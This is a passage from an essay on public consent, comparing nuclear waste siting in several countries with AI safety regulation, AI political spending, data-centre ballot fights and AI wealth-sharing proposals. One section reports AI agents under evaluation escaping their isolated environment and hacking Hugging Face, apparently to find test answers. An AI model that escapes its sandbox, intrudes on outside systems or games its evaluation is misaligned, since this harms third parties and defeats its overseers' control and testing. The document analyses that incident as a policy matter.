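Sweden succeeded after several failures. In the late 1970s and 1980s, drilling teams looking for suitable rock met local protests and sometimes had to leave. SKB, the waste company owned by the power companies, then invited municipalities to volunteer for preliminary studies. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, held referendums after taking part. About 70% of voters in Storuman said no in 1995, as did 54% in Malå in 1997, and SKB withdrew from both.

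SKB then concentrated on places that already had nuclear facilities. After detailed studies in Oskarshamn and Östhammar, both of which have reactors, it chose Östhammar in 2009. The industry had promised the two municipalities local investment worth up to 2 billion kronor, with three-quarters going to the one that lost, so neither had to win the repository to benefit, and it was harder to accuse either of selling its consent. Östhammar's council voted in favour by 38 to 7 in 2020, the government approved the project in 2022, and construction started in January 2025. SKB expects to start burying fuel in the late 2030s.

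Sweden's municipal veto is weaker than Finland's because the government can override it if the need is exceptional and no other site is suitable. No government has used this power for nuclear waste. SKB's withdrawal from Storuman and Malå was stronger evidence than the wording of the law that a municipality could refuse.

### Switzerland takes away a veto

Switzerland first tried to build a repository for its less radioactive waste at Wellenberg, a mountain in the small canton of Nidwalden. The host village, Wolfenschiessen, accepted the plan, but the canton also had to agree, and 52% of its voters rejected the repository in 1995. Nagra, the national waste body, then asked only to dig an exploratory tunnel, and in 2002 the canton rejected that too, by a wider margin. Parliament responded with a nuclear energy law, in force since 2005, that took away the cantons' veto. Now the federal government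 and parliament choose the site, and opponents can force a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures.

In 2008 the government started a new search that covered the whole country. Nagra proposed narrowing it to two areas, but the nuclear safety regulator, ENSI, insisted on keeping a third, Nördlich Lägern, near the German border. ENSI's *Swiss federal authorities* reports that Nagra investigated all three and in September 2022 chose Nördlich Lägern, the one it had wanted to drop. Nagra says that this site has the largest safety margins. The repository's entrance would be in Stadel, a municipality of a little over 2,000 people in the canton of Zurich, and neither Stadel nor the canton can refuse the repository.

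Switzerland is the best available evidence that governments can choose a site without local consent. It lost twice under the old rules, then found a site without the veto and applied for a licence in November 2024. But the choice hasn't yet faced a national vote. Nagra's *Media dossier* forecasts a government decision in 2029, parliamentary approval in 2030 and a referendum in 2031, with the first waste arriving around 2050. Yucca Mountain was also making progress fourteen years after Congress chose it, and that project later stalled.

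If Swiss voters approve the site, the project will still rest on consent, but from the country as a whole rather than the local community. *Nagra boss welcomes a referendum on the nuclear repository* (blue News, 2024) reports that a committee was already calling for a referendum, and that Nagra's chief executive welcomed the idea because a popular mandate might allow the project to move faster. For Stadel, this is a weak kind of consent, because most voters live elsewhere and can keep the waste away from their own homes by voting yes. Congress had much the same incentive in 1987. Germans just across the border will have no vote.

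Unlike in the American search, Swiss officials considered the whole country before choosing a site, published their reasons, and had a regulator willing to overrule Nagra. They also began negotiating compensation for the affected municipalities. If the project survives, it will suggest that a fair national procedure can make up for the lack of a local veto, but it will provide little evidence about governments that choose a site before finding reasons for it.

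### Procedure or jobs

Eurajoki and Östhammar both had a veto, and both already depended on nuclear power stations for many of their jobs. Either could explain why they agreed. A few other places had one without the other:

| Place | Who could refuse | Nuclear work nearby | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | The state, unless Congress overrode it | Nuclear weapons test site | No, 2002 |
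| Storuman and Malå, Sweden | The municipality | None | No, 1995 and 1997 |
| Wellenberg, Switzerland | The canton | None | No, 1995 and 2002 |
| Eurajoki, Finland | The municipality | Reactors | Yes, 2000 |
| Östhammar, Sweden | The municipality | Reactors | Yes, 2020 |
| South Bruce, Canada | The municipality | Reactors in the next municipality | Yes, 2024 |
| Ignace, Canada | The township | None | Yes, 2024 |

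A fair procedure does not guarantee local consent. Storuman, Malå and Nidwalden had the power to refuse and used it. Familiarity with nuclear work does not guarantee consent either, at least in a state whose veto has been overridden. Nevada had a long nuclear history, and the test site employed many people, but the state still fought the Yucca Mountain repository for decades.

Canada only partly fits the explanation that existing nuclear jobs make communities willing to take waste. Its waste organisation promised to build only where the host community was willing, and by 2019 it had narrowed its search to two areas of Ontario. South Bruce, near one of the world's largest nuclear power stations, voted yes by only about 51% to 49%. Ignace, a former mining town far from any reactor, was much keener, and the organisation chose the site near Ignace in November 2024, with the agreement of the Wabigoon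 Lake Ojibway Nation. Ignace wanted jobs but had no nuclear industry to protect. Utah and Oklahoma, which have volunteered for the American programme, have no commercial reactors either.

Economic need probably explains much of why some places agree to host a repository, and the procedure explains why their agreement lasts. A veto may not create much consent, but it helps a waste company find consent quickly, because places that don't want the repository can say so before the company has spent billions on them. The two referendums in northern Sweden delayed SKB by a few years, while Nevada's opposition delayed the United States by several decades.

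The level of government that holds the veto also matters. Officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is, told the Department of Energy in 2013 that they were willing to host the repository, and Wolfenschiessen accepted a Swiss one. In each case the surrounding state or canton, which would get fewer of the jobs but still share the risk and the stigma, said no. Finland and Sweden asked only the municipality, the body most likely to agree. People in neighbouring towns might reasonably object that they had no say.

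### Why a veto makes the bargain credible

A repository requires trust over an unusually long time. Finland expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s, and no one who agrees to host a site will be alive to see whether it leaks in 10,000 years. A host town has to believe that the company will report problems, the regulator will act on them, and later governments won't double the amount of waste or cancel the payments.

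A veto makes these promises easier to believe. The company can't proceed until it has answered the town's questions and offered terms the town prefers to no deal. It also has reason to behave well during the years of study, because a cover-up could lose it the site. A town that agrees under these conditions has decided that the benefits outweigh the risk, and its residents can't easily say someone dumped the waste on them. In Levi's terms, they are not suckers, because they could have left the task to someone else.

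In Nevada, by contrast, Congress showed that it could rewrite the selection rules when they became inconvenient, so the state had little reason to believe later promises about safety or money. If Congress could choose Nevada because it was weak, it could break its promises for the same reason, so it made sense for the state to fight. Nevada's politicians also learned that opposing the repository won votes, and a small state can gain influence later, as Nevada did through Reid. For similar reasons, money offered to a place that can't refuse may look like a bribe, and in one Swiss survey an offer of money reduced acceptance.

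This explanation fits Nevada better than Switzerland. Stadel has no veto, yet resistance there has so far been milder than in Nevada, possibly because people can see that officials compared the whole country first. Finland's success may also be partly due to conditions that are hard to copy. It is a small country with high trust in public authorities, and its repository in Eurajoki takes only Finnish waste.

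### Companies instead of towns

A waste repository burdens one place to benefit everyone else, and it needs that place's land. AI safety rules burden a few companies to protect a large, scattered public, and a regulator can demand test results without first persuading a town. The nearest equivalent of a municipal veto would be a company's right to refuse a rule. Hardly anyone would consider that fair, because the company creates the risk, whereas Nevada did not create the waste.

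Delay also helps different sides in the two cases. It helped Nevada, because each year without funding for the repository kept the waste out. Delaying an AI safety rule would help developers, who could keep releasing models until it took effect. Nevada held up a law for decades despite starting with only four members of Congress, and the AI industry has far more influence. Any determined, well-organised opponent of AI safety rules will probably be the industry, and giving the public a say will not remove its reasons to resist.

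The rules for storing waste at power stations are a closer match to AI safety regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires American nuclear plants to keep their spent fuel safely in cooling pools or in steel and concrete casks. Its rules bind a small number of licensed companies, and no town can veto them. They have kept working at 80 sites while the government has failed to find a repository, including 26 sites where the reactors have shut down and no longer earn money. The public distrust of nuclear power and the regulator were the same in both cases, but the government could enforce safety rules on companies and could not force a state to take the waste. The companies wanted to keep their licences, which gave the regulator leverage that the Department of Energy never had over Nevada.

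Some AI measures do resemble siting, because they concentrate a burden on people who did not create the risk. Deciding where to build data centres is one. An order to halt a system could be another, if a region's hospitals or a large group of workers depended on it more than everyone else did. These people might ask why they should bear the burden of everyone's safety. A regulator would have a better answer than Congress gave Nevada if it had agreed in advance on how to consult and compensate them.

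Congress left the 1987 amendment in force without funding it, much as the FDA kept its formal powers but lost staff. An AI safety law could end up the same way if legislators kept the popular requirement to test models but stopped paying the people who check the tests. Voters would be much less likely to notice that than a repeal.

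## From public support to rules that are enforced

Public support has not been enough to produce strict AI safety rules in Britain or the United States. As of December 2026, Britain has no law on the most powerful models. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, though California, New York and Illinois have passed state laws. The European Union's rules for the most powerful models took effect in 2025.

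### What lawmakers enacted

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess whether their products could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to hire outside auditors every year, and to be able to shut a model down. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

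A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that left out the audits and the shutdown requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the new law also gives companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, and caps fines at $1 million. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $100 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing.

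Industry lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI among the bill's opponents. One of the bill's sponsors said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The resulting law closely follows California's, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. In July 2026, Illinois's governor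 signed a law that goes further. KPMG says it requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year.

In California and New York, legislators passed a stricter bill than the governor would accept. Polls showed that the public favoured regulation throughout, so public opinion can't explain the difference. The arguments were about details such as reporting deadlines and the size of fines, which few voters follow. Culpepper expects business to win in this kind of quiet politics.

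Congress has produced only drafts. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published one that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

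The gap between public opinion and law is widest in Britain, where 85% of adults want stronger AI laws. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It won the election, but its government has not introduced a bill. Ministers reportedly held one back in early 2025, partly to align with the Trump administration. If so, a foreign government influenced the timing more than the British public did.

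### Why majorities get less than they ask for

Money is the most visible explanation. In the United States, super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run an investment firm, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a major donor. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

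Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a New York primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is weak evidence about what voters think of safety rules, since both leading candidates favoured them. But legislators elsewhere will have noticed that sponsoring such rules can bring millions of dollars in ads against them.

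According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026), money has the most influence when voters are focused on other issues, and AI was rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign. A legislator who agrees to a weaker reporting deadline can expect to please the industry and anger very few constituents.

Distrust of both parties makes this worse. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans, whose own party was in power. The survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate, would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than President Trump. On AI regulation, 24% answered "about the same", the highest share for any of the eight. People who see no difference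 between the parties on AI have no reason to switch their vote over it, even if they strongly want rules.

However, party loyalty still shaped most of the answers. Among Democrats, 73% said Harris would have done better on AI regulation, compared with 8% of Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the survey, thinks either party could win support by convincing voters that it has the right approach. These data can't separate the effects of money, low salience and distrust on the gap between public opinion and law, because all three were present in every case.

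### What companies must do

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can sue companies that break these rules.

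According to an official California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no standards for the frameworks. A company has to explain whether and how it manages the risks, so one that promises little has few commitments it could break. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a first step. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules might lock in bad policy, and that the companies hold most of the expertise. It therefore recommends that the state let companies design their own safeguards, then check their claims and use the evidence to write better rules. This only works if the state can check the claims, and the report concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and get fuller information on serious incidents.

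New York's law will impose similar duties from January 2027. It lets regulators write detailed rules, whereas California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update the definitions in its own law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these duties and can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

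| Law | Status | Deadline for incident reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

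The hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue, whose fines under California's law were far too small, could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe. But the Commission has had the power to fine these companies for only a few months, so it is not yet clear whether it will use that power against a large American company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

California's law faced its first serious test within seven months. In July 2026, AI agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for the answers to the test. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days.

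OpenAI had no duty to report any of this under SB 53. A state emergency official told legislators at an August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models, but only outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

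Because SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, OpenAI could also decide what independent investigators looked at. It let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, but limited their review to 18 days of activity. OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. At the company's request, the researchers agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

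Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress at the time, believes the bill would have covered the attack. He had a personal interest in that conclusion, but the vetoed bill did include annual outside audits, which would at least have allowed someone to ask the questions that OpenAI ruled out. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed the bill, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation.

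### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules rather than on SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the nuisance rules cover interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the central allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

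Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count more violations than that. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each misleading communication separately under this law and a related one on false advertising, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million. Bonta also wants OpenAI to hand over any profits from the alleged violations. A court order could matter more than the money, since Bonta wants a judge to make the company change how it works (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

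The Florida Attorney General has also used general consumer law against OpenAI, in a suit filed in June 2026 that accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. This partly supports the view that safety rules can work without broad public consent. These consumer laws are far older than ChatGPT, and officials could use them without anyone first winning a campaign for AI regulation. But prosecutors can use them only after something has gone wrong, and neither consumer law nor nuisance law sets out how a developer should test a model. Bonta's suit was less than a month old in early December, so it will be a while before a court decides whether to accept this use of the laws.

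The attack also changed the politics of the subject in California. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed a year earlier, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported. Newsom signed two bills on the independent assessment of AI systems, including one that sets up a state registry of AI auditors. In November the governor's office went further and published recommendations from a review that Newsom had ordered. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include:

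- baseline safety standards set by the state for all AI companies
- independent testing while a model is being trained, developed and used
- power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- power to cap AI systems that design their own successors without human input.

Newsom was now proposing mandatory outside checks and a way to shut models down, both of which were in the bill he vetoed in 2024. Polls had favoured regulation both times. The main difference was a public scandal centred on a well-known company, much as Culpepper's account of the Goldman Sachs hearing would predict. But Newsom's proposals are still only recommendations, and he leaves office in January 2027. The next governor and the legislature will have to decide whether to make them law, and by then the public may have lost interest in the attack.

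### Delays and overrides

The most direct threat to state laws has come from the federal government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may make other states hesitate.

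The Senate vote was nearly unanimous, though most voters had probably never heard of the issue. Much of the resistance came from people with their own reasons to care, including state attorneys general of both parties who didn't want to lose their powers, and conservatives such as Steve Bannon. Public opinion made their position easier to defend, but there is little evidence that it decided the vote.

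In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead on regulating AI, but that doesn't mean they wanted to cancel state rules before federal ones exist. Most of the same respondents thought government had done too little. The 2025 ban would have removed state rules without replacing them. Since then, proposals to override the states have offered more in return. The House draft of June 2026 included regular audits, and the Senate draft included a power to block unsafe models. Their sponsors seem to have concluded that they can't get preemption without some safety rules. If so, opposition to the first attempt has already improved the terms, even though nothing has passed.

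In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for a delay. The proposal did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models. It fits poorly with the idea that rules last longer when they touch people's lives, since it would delay the rules protecting job applicants and borrowers. Delay is a fairly safe way for politicians to weaken a popular law, because no one has to vote against the protection itself.

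### Where the discontent has gone

Americans have had much more success opposing data centres, the warehouses full of computers that AI runs on. The largest use as much electricity as a city. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed building new ones in their area (31% strongly), while 21% were in favour.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio held 21 of these votes. Towns including Piqua and Urbana banned data centres outright, and others, such as Defiance, banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some Illinois communities backed a moratorium on large projects. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

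These results somewhat exaggerate the opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. But winning 40 out of 41 votes is remarkable when Congress has not passed any AI safety law.

Opponents probably won so often because a town controls its land and planning rules, which lets a majority of its voters stop a project. No comparable group of citizens can stop a company from releasing an untested model. Nevada's resistance to nuclear waste showed how effective local refusal can be, and people whose main complaint may be about AI companies in general can now use the same tool.

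Most of the complaints that reporters recorded, though, were about the buildings. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. Others mentioned water and noise. Unfair gains came up in Texas, which exempts data centres from its sales tax. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites research projecting that this tax break will cost close to $3.3 billion. Matthew Rodriguez, a community organiser in El Paso, said people understood that those closing schools for lack of money "are also giving billions to data centers". The voters he describes were objecting to public money going to rich companies, not asking for safety tests.

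### What the midterm elections changed

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres also helped shape some congressional races. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

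In these elections, a national swing to the Democrats seems to have mattered more than candidates' positions on AI. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found the next day that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. But most Republicans backed by Public First, the network that wants stronger safeguards, also lost, so the results are not clear evidence of a vote against the AI industry. White's figures also include cryptocurrency money, which makes it harder to tell what voters thought of AI.

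OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs were by then changing their tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. If candidates come to see industry support as a liability, the companies will find it harder to weaken safety bills, even if voters were first angry about something else. The data centre campaigns may therefore help safety regulation, because they have taught politicians that opposing AI companies can win votes.

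They could also draw attention away from it. A ban in Piqua doesn't change how a developer tests a model, and the company can usually build somewhere else. As with the bonus tax of 2009, politicians can satisfy angry voters this way without taking a position on audits or shutdown powers. If enough towns refuse, a shortage of computing power might, as a side effect, slow AI development and give regulators more time, but it would hold back careful developers as much as careless ones.

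The next Congress will help show which effect is larger. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith and colleagues think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Trump will still be president, so a safety law would need either his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. It will also become clearer whether the new members who campaigned against data centres are willing to vote for audits and shutdown powers, which almost none of their voters asked about.

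## Proposals to give the public a share of AI's gains

While voters in El Paso resented tax breaks for data centres, politicians from both main American parties and some AI companies have proposed giving the public a share of AI's gains. Their plans range from paying people for their data to putting half of the industry's shares in a public fund. Depending on the plan, a person might receive about $6 a year or several thousand dollars.

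### Paying people for their data

A data dividend is a payment to people for the use of data they produced. Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl and three colleagues made an influential case for such payments in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018). They argue that writing reviews and posting photos is like work because it improves technology companies' products, including AI systems that may later replace paid workers. The companies instead treat the data as something users leave behind for free. Payment would give people an income and a reason to supply better data. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest that data unions could negotiate for many people at once, because one user has no bargaining power against a platform.

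In his first annual address as governor of California, in February 2019, Gavin Newsom said that consumers should share in the wealth that companies create from their data, and that he had asked his staff to design a data dividend. He didn't say how large it would be or who would calculate it, and the state never adopted one.

Facebook's accounts give a rough idea of what Californians could have expected. In 2018 the company earned about $112 in revenue per user in the United States and Canada, and its profit was about 40% of revenue. Assuming the same margin everywhere, that is roughly $45 of profit per user. If a law had required Facebook to hand over half of its profit, each of these users would have received about $22 for the year. The payment would have been far smaller outside North America, because advertisers pay less to reach people there.

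An equal payment also ignores how much each person contributed, which is very hard to measure. The obvious method is to calculate what a company would lose without one person's data, but for almost everyone that is nothing. Suppose a medical AI model needs one good description of a disease, and two patients have each written one. The model is worth $100 with either or both descriptions and nothing with neither. The company would lose no money without one of them, so this method values each description at zero, although together they are worth $100.

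The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this result by averaging what each person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. A given patient comes first half of the time and adds $100, and comes second the other half and adds nothing, so each is credited with $50. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the formula to training data in 2019. But an exact calculation requires training the model on every possible combination of contributors. Twenty people make more than a million combinations, and large language models learn from the writing of many millions of people.

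A government could avoid the problem by taxing the companies and paying everyone the same amount. The data would then only be the moral argument for an ordinary tax. Sanders uses it this way, arguing that the public should own part of AI because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge.

### Promises made in advance

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a contract instead of a tax. An AI developer would promise, before it became extremely profitable, to give away a rising share of any profits that were large compared with the whole world's output. In one of their illustrative schedules, the company gives:

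- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output
- 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output
- 20% of profits between 1% and 10%
- 50% of anything above that.

World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, rounded here to $100 trillion for simplicity. A company with $300 billion in profit would give away 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, which is about 25 cents for each person on Earth. A company with $2 trillion in profit would owe $9 billion on the 1% band and $200 billion on the 20% band, for a total of $209 billion, or about $25 per person.

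O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might agree because the promise costs little while such profits are unlikely, and could win them goodwill from governments and employees. They also argued that American company law would allow directors to sign it. But the promise would fall due when the company was rich enough to fight it in court for decades, or to move profits into a business that hadn't signed.

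OpenAI has already changed a promise of this kind. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. When it reorganised in October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The non-profit may well do better under the new arrangement, but people outside the company had little power to preserve the old one.

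OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a much larger plan in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. The government would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, and privately held land at 2.5% of its value, payable in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult citizen. Altman put American companies at about $50 trillion and land at $30 trillion, so the taxes would raise about $2 trillion a year, or $8,000 for each of 250 million adults. He expected these values to roughly double in a decade and estimated a payment of about $13,500 a year by then.

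Citizens would own the shares individually under this plan, so no official would control a large block of votes. The tax would transfer ownership slowly, since an investor who gave up 2.5% of a holding each year would still have half of it after 27 years.

### Half of the industry

On 18 June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to tax the equity of AI companies. Its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes a one-time 50% tax on the equity of companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales, payable in shares within 90 days. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public owned part of the AI business only. A company that reached the threshold later would owe the tax then, so a start-up whose yearly AI sales rose from $199 million to $200 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its shares.

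All existing shareholders would pay in proportion to what they own, including pension funds and ordinary savers as well as the founders whom Sanders calls oligarchs.

Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. The bill sets a yearly payout of 5%, which would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. The government could use the money for direct payments or for services such as health care and housing.

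The fund probably could not pay this much. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends. He acknowledged that many AI firms don't currently make a profit. To supply the full amount, companies would have to pay out 5% of their market value in dividends each year. Microsoft and Alphabet, which are very profitable, have recently paid less than 1%, and Nvidia less than 0.1%. If the fund's companies averaged 0.5%, it would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person.

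The fund's managers could use their votes to demand higher dividends. But an unprofitable company would have to borrow or cut spending to pay them, and it might cut safety research.

Those managers would be the seven members of an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety, and others to people who represent labour, privacy and public safety. No party could hold more than four seats. The commission might still not be fully independent, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* could allow a president to dismiss members over policy.

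In the press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow [AI] down". The plan is therefore meant partly as safety oversight, although it sets no testing or reporting standards. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and a new version could still face President Trump's veto.

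### A 5% stake and the administration's talks

In June, Trump was also considering public ownership on a smaller scale. In early July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and OpenAI wanted other AI companies to offer similar stakes.

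CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports a valuation of $852 billion, which would make a 5% stake in OpenAI worth $42.6 billion. If the stake paid out 5% a year, as Sanders's fund would, it would yield about $2.1 billion a year, or $6 for each American. If OpenAI grew to $3 trillion, the payment would be about $22. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the payment would be about $100, again assuming the companies paid enough in dividends.

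Nobody has settled who would receive the money. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). According to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America’s Kids* (2025), the law allows Trump Accounts to hold only broad funds that track the American stock market. Bessent's plan would therefore require Congress to change the law, or the government to sell the AI shares and invest the proceeds.

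In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Patterson and Mallaby considered a more generous case, in which the government would take 5% of the twelve largest American AI companies, including Apple, and divide it among citizens under 18. Each would get a one-off sum of a little under $20,000. Mallaby thought even this would be too little for a generation whose job prospects AI had badly damaged.

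By autumn the discussion had not led to an agreement. On 7 October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the AI wealth fund as an idea "circulating". Axios had noted in July that a deal with AI companies would probably need an act of Congress. The government got its shares in the chipmaker Intel by converting grants it had already promised, but it has no comparable grants to exchange for shares in OpenAI.

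Other politicians would tax the companies. Fortune (2026) describes a House proposal from September, sponsored by Greg Casar, for a tax on large AI companies that would rise automatically with unemployment. The money would pay for jobs in fields such as construction, childcare and elder care. Unlike dividends, a tax on sales would raise money even from companies that make no profit. But companies would probably pass some of it on in higher prices, and the automation experiments suggest that people care a lot about prices.

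| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | Who decides | Rough yearly amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dividend, using half of Facebook's 2018 profit | The platform | Its users | Lawmakers | $22 per North American user |
| Windfall clause, with a profit of $2 trillion | A developer that signed | Humanity | The developer and whoever runs the fund | $25 per person worldwide |
| Altman's 2021 fund | Large companies and landowners | American adults | Congress sets the tax, and citizens own the shares | $8,000 at 2021 values |
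| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of large AI companies | Americans, in cash or services | A seven-member commission | $1,000 at most at first, perhaps $100 |
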